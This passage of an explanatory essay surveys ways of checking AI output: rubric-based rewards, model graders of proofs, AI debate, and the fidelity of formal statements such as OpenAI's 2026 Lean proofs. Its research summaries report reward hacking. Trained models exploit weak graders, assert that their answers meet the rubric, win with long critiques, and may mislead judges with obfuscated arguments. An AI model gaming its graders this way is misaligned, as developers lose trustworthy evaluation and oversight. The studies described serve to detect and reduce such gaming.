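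Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Suppose a system advises Ana about her benefit claim, and a rubric gives its answer 5 points for stating the correct amount, 3 for mentioning her right to appeal and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. If the only criterion were that the answer match a reference answer, the score would be an ordinary verifiable reward.

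Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours because rapid correction is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula correctly, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. If the reference answer were wrong, a grader that followed the rubric would give points for the mistake.

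The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested its medical advice on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best version scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a grader's overall marks from 1 to 10. It gained up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains came from having the grader read the whole rubric and then give a single overall mark, not from the weighted sum.

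A further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps to explain the improvement:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall mark | 23.9 |
| Overall mark, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the grader only a rubric worked about as well as showing it the reference answer. Rubrics worked best when they contained expert knowledge, most of which came from someone who had already answered the question.

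The HealthBench figures have another weakness. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the main tests, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

### Models that learn to please the grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the grader newly counted as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, a panel of three leading models unanimously judged unmet.

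With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false by the panel's standard. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't rise. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in medicine just as the smaller one had. Many of the grader's errors were simple, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, or counting a claim as stated when the answer only implied it.

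A better grader solves only part of the problem. The panel compared answers from before and after training with the strong medical grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

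Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason for this. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for containing something, and under 9 per cent to penalizing errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but listing every way it could mislead is very hard. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel consists of models that may share blind spots. Still, the result suggests that models can exploit an incomplete rubric much as they exploit an incomplete formal specification.

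*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder trick, in which trained models gained credit by asserting that their answers were correct or met the rubric. Scores fell when a grader was told not to reward such claims alone. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

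Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never has a fixed target. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training. Motwani and colleagues have the grader compare answers in pairs and add a new criterion every 50 or 100 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On HealthBench, the method improved the original model's score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for a fixed rubric and 13.5 per cent for rubrics written for each question. These results show that training against an imperfect judge can produce real improvement, at least for a time.

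A rubric score guarantees only the arithmetic. Given the grader's decisions about Ana's advice, 0.7 is the right total. Treating it as a measure of quality assumes that the grader applies each criterion correctly, even to answers from a model trained against that grader, and that the rubric includes everything important. A proof also depends on its specification, but a sound kernel rejects an invalid proof however confidently it is written.

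### Model graders of informal proofs

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language provide a clearer test of model graders, since experts largely agree on what makes a proof correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to find faults in such proofs. Because graders sometimes invent faults, it added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults were real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work. As the proofs became harder to assess, it used more computation for grading, which let it label new training examples without human help.

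*QED-Nano* (2026) describes a much smaller model for writing proofs. Its developers compared possible graders with human marks on 438 solutions to 22 competition problems. They disregarded consistent differences in severity because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, and a grader that gives every attempt an extra point still ranks them correctly. But the extra point does matter when someone wants to know whether a particular proof is right.

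Agreement with human graders is easy to overstate. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that only about 30 per cent of the solutions in its data deserve a pass, so a grader that failed every solution without reading it would agree with the experts 71.5 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

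In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 solutions for experts to mark from 0 to 7. Two experts agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76, a measure that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. None of the 20 models tested did as well. The experts were also an imperfect standard. They gave exactly the same mark only 58 per cent of the time, though they were within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time.

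The team's own method has a model argue for each possible mark and then judge how fair each argument is. It makes more attempts for the marks that look most promising. Its kappa was 26.4 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method.

Model graders can disagree widely even when their average is close to the human experts'. In *MathNet* (2026), four models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad problems. Their scores ranged from 31.4 to 72.2 per cent but averaged 46.0, close to the experts' 46.8. For GPT-5, in one of the test's settings, the models averaged 87.1 and the experts 76.8. The models ranked the systems in broadly the same order as the experts did, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for certifying a proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges also gave inflated grades to university-level proofs. The judges' bias towards models from their own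 family was too small to explain the inflation.

Graders of informal proofs have one advantage over proof assistants. They read the theorem as the mathematician wrote it, so nobody has to translate it into Lean and then check whether the translation is faithful. They may still misunderstand the theorem. Their guarantee is statistical. A grader with a known error rate on a sample of proofs should do about as well on similar proofs, but proofs by a writer trained against that grader may differ from the sample.

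### Debate between AI systems

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

In the holiday example, one system, Alice, suggests Alaska and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The traveller prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller sees only the one line of argument that the two competing systems have chosen, not every consideration about every destination. Dung's mathematical theory of argument required somebody to list which arguments attack which, whereas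 in a debate each system has a reason to find the attacks itself.

An arithmetic version shows how much a weak judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 prime numbers from 0 to 15, when there are 6.

1. Alice has to divide her claim between the two halves of the range. She says there are 4 primes from 0 to 7 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure.
2. She says there is 1 prime from 8 to 11 and there are 2 from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure again.
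3. She says there is 1 in the pair 12 and 13, and 1 in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second pair.
4. She says that 14 isn't prime and 15 is. Bob challenges 15.
5. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test whether one number was prime. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 challenges would be enough.

Irving and colleagues generalize this into a theorem. If both sides play as well as possible, a debate before a suitable fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, such a judge can check answers only to problems in NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never errs, rather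 than a person. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people.

Later theorists made the assumptions more realistic. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarize a 2023 result in which the debaters have only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs still less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate that the judge has to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a debate about any function that a circuit of size s can compute. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million components.

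Some of this work treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses this model to design debates that rarely consult the oracle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the verifier in such protocols is an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. The theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so they don't protect against prejudice in those answers. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

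Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater uses so many steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one, despite being sure the argument is wrong. Bob avoided this problem because he could count the primes in every range. Carro and colleagues describe a 2025 protocol that aims to reduce the problem by having one system prove claims and another estimate how likely they are to be true.

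Even in theory, then, debate's guarantee depends on the opponent, unlike that of a proof. If Bob is careless, or Alice persuades him to cooperate, her false count stands. A kernel would reject an invalid proof of the same count even if no one challenged it.

### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about a story that only the debaters or the adviser could read. They were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between humans and 74 per cent after consulting a human adviser. When AI systems took these roles, the figures were 78 per cent for debate and 80 per cent for consultancy, which isn't a clear difference. The AI systems quoted much less of the story than the human debaters.

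Quotation seems to matter a great deal in debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that, of the judges who gave feedback, 75 per cent found debates easier to judge than consultancies and 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotes. But in a debate about a fair housing policy, the debaters have no hidden text to quote that settles the matter. Carro and colleagues report that when debaters have no such private source, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

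Judges' existing beliefs can also interfere with their judgement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong views. After debates, human judges were 70.1 per cent accurate, while language models that imitated judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate.

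Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct false beliefs about unfamiliar technologies. Some judges, for example, initially believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Across five experiments with 507 people, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, or one copy argued alone as a consultant. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

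These are real gains, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. A judge who is wrong in four cases out of ten is much less reliable than a proof checker. The team also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't reliably help. In panels of copies of one model, judges that began in a correct minority yielded to the majority more often than judges that began in a mistaken one.

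### Training through debate

Debate could be more useful in training, where a judge faces the same opponent millions of times. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in another a second copy of the trained model first criticized the solution and received a higher reward if the judge rejected the solution. The team had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

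Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the trained model learned what the judge would accept. The model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one and 77.3 when trained directly on the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. It may be more valuable that accuracy stayed near its peak, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

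When Kenton and colleagues let the critic write at any length, it also cheated, winning almost every time with long criticisms that impressed the judge. They had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from properly explaining a complicated mistake. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Evaluation or verification?

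A defender of formal methods can object that forecast scores, rubric marks and debate verdicts are evaluations, not verification, and that calling them verification wrongly implies that they are as authoritative as proof. The objection is correct if "verification" means proof against a specification.

In the wider sense, a check verifies a claim if it reliably separates true claims from false ones. Checking a payslip and repeating an experiment both count. Formal verification also relies on this kind of check when someone judges whether the specification is right. If the specification is wrong, a fallible check of the real question can be more useful than an exact formal one.

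A judge's reliability can change, unlike a kernel's. Suppose 30 per cent of the answers a system produces are good, and a judge passes 90 per cent of the good answers and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 27 good and 7 bad, so an answer that passes is good 79 per cent of the time. The system then learns to disguise its mistakes, and the judge starts passing half of the bad answers. It now passes 27 good and 35 bad, so an answer that passes is good only 44 per cent of the time. Any accuracy figure published for the judge before the change is now out of date, even though the judge's instructions are the same.

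A bug-free kernel protects equally well against provers of any strength. To claim something similar for a judge, developers would have to keep testing the judge on the current system's answers, using evidence that the system hasn't trained against. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their panel, and Kenton and colleagues with their answer key. Without a stronger judge or an answer key, it is much harder to tell that a judge has stopped working.

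A single task can also use both kinds of checking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each rubric into criteria that a program can check and criteria that need a judge. For the criteria a program can check, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. Meeting additional criteria can't make up for failing an essential one. On 15 tests of reasoning about images, models trained this way scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models rewarded only for their final answers. For Ana's advice, a program could check the amount of the benefit, and a judge could decide whether the explanation was clear.

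## When a formal statement means what the informal claim means

A human or AI judge can read an answer in ordinary language, but a kernel checks only a formal statement. Its verdict is useful only if that statement means the same as the informal claim people wanted to check. Because of the grounding regress, no further derivation can establish that it does, though people can still have good or bad reasons to believe it. Philosophers of logic have tried to identify the good reasons, and in a few cases these are so strong that hardly anyone doubts the match.

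### Matching truth conditions

A simple idea is that a formula is a good translation if it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the sentence. Baumgartner and Lampert (2007), in *Adequate Formalization*, defend a strict version of this. One of their examples is "Cameron is a mother or Cameron is a woman". Let p stand for "Cameron is a mother", q for "Cameron is a woman" and ∨ for "or". The obvious translation is p ∨ q, and logic considers four cases:

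| p (mother) | q (woman) | p ∨ q | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | true | no |
| false | true | true | yes |
| false | false | false | yes |

In the second row, the formula is true in a situation that makes no sense, because on the usual understanding every mother is a woman. Other philosophers ignore such rows. Baumgartner and Lampert object that this changes what the logical symbols mean. They would analyse "mother" as "woman who has a child". If r stands for "Cameron has a child", the translation becomes (r ∧ q) ∨ q. Now all four combinations of r and q are possible, and the formula is true exactly when q is, so the original sentence amounts to "Cameron is a woman".

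This standard is demanding because the formula has to express every connection of meaning that matters to the argument. Baumgartner and Lampert admit that ordinary language often provides no suitable analysis, so people can adequately formalize much less than they think. Even "mother" is hard to analyse now that one woman can carry a baby conceived from another woman's egg.

Baumgartner and Lampert also conclude that a formula can't show someone whether an argument is valid, because to know that the formula fits, that person must already know when the sentences are true and which of them follow from which. Formalizing can make the structure of the reasoning visible, but "a logical formalism can never revise informal reasoning". They think the formula is always at fault if the two conflict.

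If Baumgartner and Lampert were right, a proof assistant could never catch a mistake in a lawyer's argument, only a mistake in its translation. That seems too strong for long arguments. Suppose a housing policy has forty provisions. Officials can judge when an applicant satisfies each one, but nobody can foresee how all forty interact. If a prover derives that no applicant can qualify, the officials may find a mistranslation, or they may find that the policy they wrote excludes everyone. Baumgartner and Lampert's conclusion is more convincing for short arguments, where anyone who understands the sentences can already see what follows.

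### Matching patterns of inference

Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda replied in *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013) that treating translation as an analysis of meaning creates more problems than it solves. They compare inferences instead. *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (Reinmuth, 2020) sets out their two principles. A formula is acceptable only if every formally valid argument that uses it corresponds to an argument that speakers find correct. Of two acceptable formulas, the better one makes valid more of the arguments that speakers find correct. Every formula has infinitely many consequences, so in practice people test it on a sample of arguments.

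On this view, formal results can correct informal judgements. Someone may change a formula because it permits a bad inference, or give up an intuition because it conflicts with a system that otherwise works well. The aim is reflective equilibrium, in which the rules and the judgements about particular cases support each other. Baumgartner and Lampert object that criteria which are open to discussion are not criteria. But scientists also revise both theories and measurements when the two conflict, and their tests are still informative. The officials with the impossible housing policy would be doing something similar.

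Reinmuth shows that testing one formula at a time can go wrong. An old example is the argument "Every horse is an animal, therefore every head of a horse is a head of an animal." With ∃ for "there is", here are two candidate translations of the conclusion:

- A: ∀x (∃y (Horse(y) ∧ HeadOf(x, y)) → ∃y (Animal(y) ∧ HeadOf(x, y)))
- B: ∀x ((Horse(x) ∧ ∃y HeadOf(y, x)) → (Animal(x) ∧ ∃y HeadOf(y, x)))

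A is about heads, and is true if anything that is the head of a horse is the head of an animal. B is about horses, and is true if every horse with a head is an animal with a head. Both follow from "every horse is an animal", so we can't tell from the original argument which is right.

Further tests may even favour B. One example is the argument "Every head of a horse is a head of an animal. Therefore, if Fury is a horse that has a head, Fury is an animal that has a head." Speakers will probably accept it, since everyone knows that horses are animals. B makes the argument valid and A doesn't.

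The problem appears when we change the words: "Every child of a mother is a child of a father. Therefore, if Martha is a mother who has a child, Martha is a father who has a child." This is a bad argument, because the father is somebody else. But a defender of B can reply that the sentences about horses and mothers have different logical forms. The test was supposed to determine the logical form, so it can't assume that the two sentences share one.

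Reinmuth's remedy is to assess the translations of many sentences together and to compare whole chains of reasoning, including the intermediate steps. When someone explains in ordinary words why the head of a particular horse is the head of an animal, a formal proof can follow the explanation step by step if it uses A, but not if it uses B. Likewise, if an AI system translates a contract clause by clause, every formula could pass its own tests while the translation as a whole has the wrong meaning.

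The translator also has to choose a vocabulary. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give the example "Every student passed some exam". A formula might have separate symbols for exams and for passing them, a single symbol for the property of having passed some exam, or further symbols for grades. Each can be correct, but the second can't express which exam a student passed. They argue that whether a formula is faithful is not well defined until somebody fixes what its symbols mean.

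Brunello and colleagues found no research that directly evaluates how well AI systems choose a vocabulary. Researchers often test translations by checking whether the formulas lead to the same conclusions as the sentences, but wrong formulas can pass this test.

### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought people often shouldn't look for an exact match. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described explication, the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one for some purpose. His example was "fish". The concept once included whales, but zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that excludes them, because they could state many more general truths about the narrower group. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, useful for stating general laws and as simple as these aims allow. Baumgartner and Lampert point out that their own standard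 is different, because Carnap's replacement need not be true in the same circumstances as the original.

An explication is therefore better or worse for its purpose, rather than right or wrong. A council might define a resident as someone who has had a registered address in the town for six months. That definition could work well for deciding who receives a benefit but badly for deciding whom to evacuate in a flood.

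Explication, which replaces an informal concept with a precise one, makes it much easier to extend formal checking beyond mathematics, but the checked result is about the new concept. If a council defines a "fair" housing policy as one that always gives a home to whoever has waited longest, a proof that its policy is fair shows only that the policy follows the waiting list. The council would mislead people if it announced the proof without mentioning the definition.

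### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Sometimes people can argue that an informal concept and a formal one apply to exactly the same things. The best-known example, from the logician Georg Kreisel's *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs* (1967), concerns validity.

Informally, a sentence of first-order logic is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever it is about. The usual formal definition is that it is true in every structure, where a structure is a set of objects together with a meaning for each symbol. These might differ. Mathematicians also use logic to talk about all sets, and there is no set of all sets. A sentence might therefore be true in every structure and yet false about the universe of sets as a whole. Kreisel closes the gap as follows:

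1. If a sentence has a derivation, it is informally valid. Anyone who examines the rules can see that they preserve truth, whatever the sentences are about.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every structure, because structures are among the things it could be about.
3. If a sentence is true in every structure, it has a derivation. Kurt Gödel proved this, his completeness theorem, in 1929.
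4. So having a derivation implies informal validity, which implies truth in every structure, which implies having a derivation. All three apply to exactly the same sentences.

The argument squeezes the informal concept between two formal ones that coincide. People still have to judge that steps 1 and 2 are correct, so the argument doesn't escape the grounding regress. But each of those judgements is much easier than judging directly whether the formal definition matches the informal concept.

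Kreisel's argument works only after logicians have agreed to ignore the meanings of ordinary words. "Cameron is a mother, therefore Cameron is a woman" seems valid to many people because of what "mother" means, but it is invalid in Kreisel's sense because it fails under other meanings of the word. Kreisel's argument also fails for second-order logic, which allows generalizations about properties as well as individuals, because that logic has no completeness theorem under its standard semantics.

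A council could use the same idea to test its definition of "resident". It would write a narrow formula that obviously covers only residents, for example by requiring a registered address in the town and a year of sleeping there every night. It would also write a wide formula that obviously covers every resident, for example by including anyone who has an address in the town or sometimes sleeps there. If everyone who met the wide formula also met the narrow one, there would be nothing left to dispute. But some people will meet only the wide one. The test identifies these people without settling their cases, so the council can discuss the student who goes home every weekend instead of arguing about the word in general.

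### The Church-Turing thesis

People calculated for thousands of years without a definition of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several. Alonzo Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus, Gödel developed a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand about systems of equations, and Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions look different, but within a few years mathematicians had proved that they cover the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper.

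The agreement between the definitions is good evidence for the thesis. Still, people who formalize a concept separately may share a mistake, as two analysts might when they translate the same benefit rule. Turing therefore also gave an argument that starts from the informal concept. He imagined a clerk working with pencil and paper who can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, see only a small part of the page at once and be in only a limited number of states of mind. Each step depends on the symbols in view and the current state, so a Turing machine can imitate the clerk one step at a time. Turing's analysis convinced Gödel, who had not been satisfied with Church's proposal.

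Nobody has found a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis in ninety years. Mathematicians rely on the thesis whenever they claim that no procedure at all can solve a problem, because their proofs cover only formally defined procedures.

### Conditions for a reliable match

Kreisel's argument and the Church-Turing thesis suggest some conditions under which people can be confident that a formal definition matches an informal concept:

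- **Settled vocabulary.** People already agree on the other terms that they need. Turing could assume that everyone knew what it was to write down a symbol.
- **Agreed test cases.** Everyone accepted that addition and multiplication can be calculated by fixed rules, so a definition that excluded them would have failed immediately.
- **A bounded domain.** Kreisel's argument covers first-order logic only. A rule that depends on six boxes on a form is easier to formalize than one that depends on anything an applicant might mention.
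- **Stability.** This matters for concepts as it does for Galois's software specifications. What counts as "reasonable" use of a phone at work has changed a great deal in twenty years.
- **Someone entitled to decide.** When a case is still open, a council can settle what its own rule means. There is no such authority for "fair" or "kind".

These conditions come in degrees, and one can sometimes make up for the lack of another. For example, a tax authority that is entitled to define terms can settle their meaning even if taxpayers would never have agreed on it.

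### Quantifiers and definitions in mathematics

Mathematics meets these conditions better than any other subject, but mismatches occur there too. One occurred in Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that the maximum density of a packing of equal spheres is π/√18, or about 74 per cent. A statement about infinite space is awkward to formalize, so Thomas Hales, who led the project, used one about large finite regions, with an error term that becomes negligible as the region grows. Hales disclosed the substitution, but somebody still has to check informally that the traditional conjecture follows from the formal statement.

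Kallel and El Louadi describe a further detail, which Scharf noticed in 2017. Hales's bound on the density inside a ball of radius r was π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. There are two ways to read this:

- For every arrangement there is a c such that the bound holds for every r.
- There is a c such that the bound holds for every arrangement and every r.

The intended statement was that one constant works for every arrangement, but in Hales's version the constant could depend on the arrangement. At a radius of 100, a constant of 1 gives a density bound of about 0.75, while a constant of 1,000 gives about 10.7, which is useless because a density can't exceed 1. Both versions still imply the conjecture, because for any single arrangement c/r shrinks towards zero as the ball grows, so the density in the limit is at most π/√18. But the weaker version gives no single estimate that applies to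 all arrangements, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of either version.

Errors seem to be more common in the benchmarks used to test AI provers. One widely used benchmark, miniF2F, has 488 problems, each stated both informally and formally. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reported discrepancies between the two statements for more than half of the problems. Some were simplifications that made the formal problem easier, and others were errors. Lean's conventions can also mislead a careless translator. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, so a formula that looks right may state something the translator didn't intend.

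A broader audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, trivially true theorems and unsound axioms, according to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A high score on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects how well a model proves statements that differ from the intended problems.

### OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026

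On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science, most of which had been open for decades. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then formalized each one in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the release included 249 pages of manuscripts and that the Lean code contained no unproved steps.

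The statements that people need to read are short compared with the proofs, which take up 379 times as many bytes by the count in Kallel and El Louadi's preprint. OpenAI put the statements in twelve separate files, which made them easy to find, but those files also contained 218 custom definitions. A statement about the multicolour Ramsey problem needed only 3 definitions, while one about spherical codes needed 60. Readers therefore have to check that each definition matches the standard concept before they can judge the theorems.

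The release's records list its review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, though they concede that it isn't proof.

The definitions also matter outside pure mathematics. One result is about how hard the closest vector problem is, a problem that underlies some of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Its statement has 40 local definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. An engineer who relies on the result to judge whether such cryptography is secure also relies on those definitions.

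Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, because many people have already examined them. The advice is sensible, but their count of 218 doesn't separate concepts that Mathlib already defines from those it lacks, which require new definitions. They also admit that bytes are a crude measure of reading effort.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast the release with a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians published a short version of the disproof that they had checked themselves, and other researchers soon accepted the result. Kallel and El Louadi attribute the difference to the lack of expert readers in August. The subject may also explain part of it, since a question about points and distances is easy to understand.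 Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The most disputed of the ten results concerns groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Every group has an associated algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups may have the same one. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that different groups can't have the same algebra if they satisfy two technical conditions, known as ICC and property (T). Two different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra would disprove the conjecture, and OpenAI claimed to have found infinitely many.

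A day later J. L. Nielsen published a critique claiming that one of the groups satisfied neither condition. 梦晨 reports that Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and saw three possible explanations. The code's definition of property (T) might not match the standard one, its lemmas might cover only part of the group, or its group might not be the one in OpenAI's manuscript.

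Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, that other commentators found an apparent error in it, and that some suspected an AI system had written it. By late August, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant.

Nielsen had also formalized the objections in Lean. According to the abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, they compile without errors or unproved steps. If the kernel is sound, it can't accept two theorems that contradict each other, so OpenAI and Nielsen must have formalized different groups or different definitions, whatever they believed they were describing. Someone could look for the difference by trying to prove in Lean that the two formal groups are the same and seeing where the attempt fails.

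Kallel and El Louadi think that reading the statement can't settle this dispute, because it depends on whether certain lemmas apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed. They seem mistaken if the formal theorem claims only that suitable groups exist, because the kernel checks every step of the proof, including whether each lemma applies. If the definitions are right and the kernel has no relevant bug, suitable groups exist whichever ones the proof uses. Of Nielsen's three explanations, only a wrong definition would then mean that the conjecture hasn't been disproved. If the code and the manuscript used different groups, the manuscript would be misleading, but the conjecture would still be false.

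So a specialist should concentrate on the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the definition of ICC is standard, but they raise a question about OpenAI's definition of property (T), which concerns the ways a group can act on certain spaces. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the definition considers only spaces in the same universe as the group. This restriction is probably harmless, because a group with property (T) is countable, and fairly small spaces are enough to test the property for a countable group. A mathematician can thus resolve some questions of fidelity by argument, although checking the proof with a kernel would not reveal them.

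Later publications have supported OpenAI's result. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) accepts OpenAI's counterexample to the conjecture and claims another. MathWorld, a reference site, treats OpenAI's family of groups as valid. Nielsen's critique was still circulating in mid-September. Neither the new counterexample nor the MathWorld entry is an audit of OpenAI's definitions, but if the new counterexample is correct, the conjecture is false even if those definitions are wrong.

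### Later OpenAI releases

The question arose again on 8 September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

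If so, the theorem is probably true, but the paper's explanation of it could be wrong. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the result holds may be studying an argument that no machine has checked. A kernel can't detect this problem because it checks only the formal proof.

A formal proof can also cover only part of an informal claim. In December OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A counterexample would be a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, provided the formal statement is right. But the papers also claim that there are infinitely many, and the accepted theorem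 doesn't cover that.

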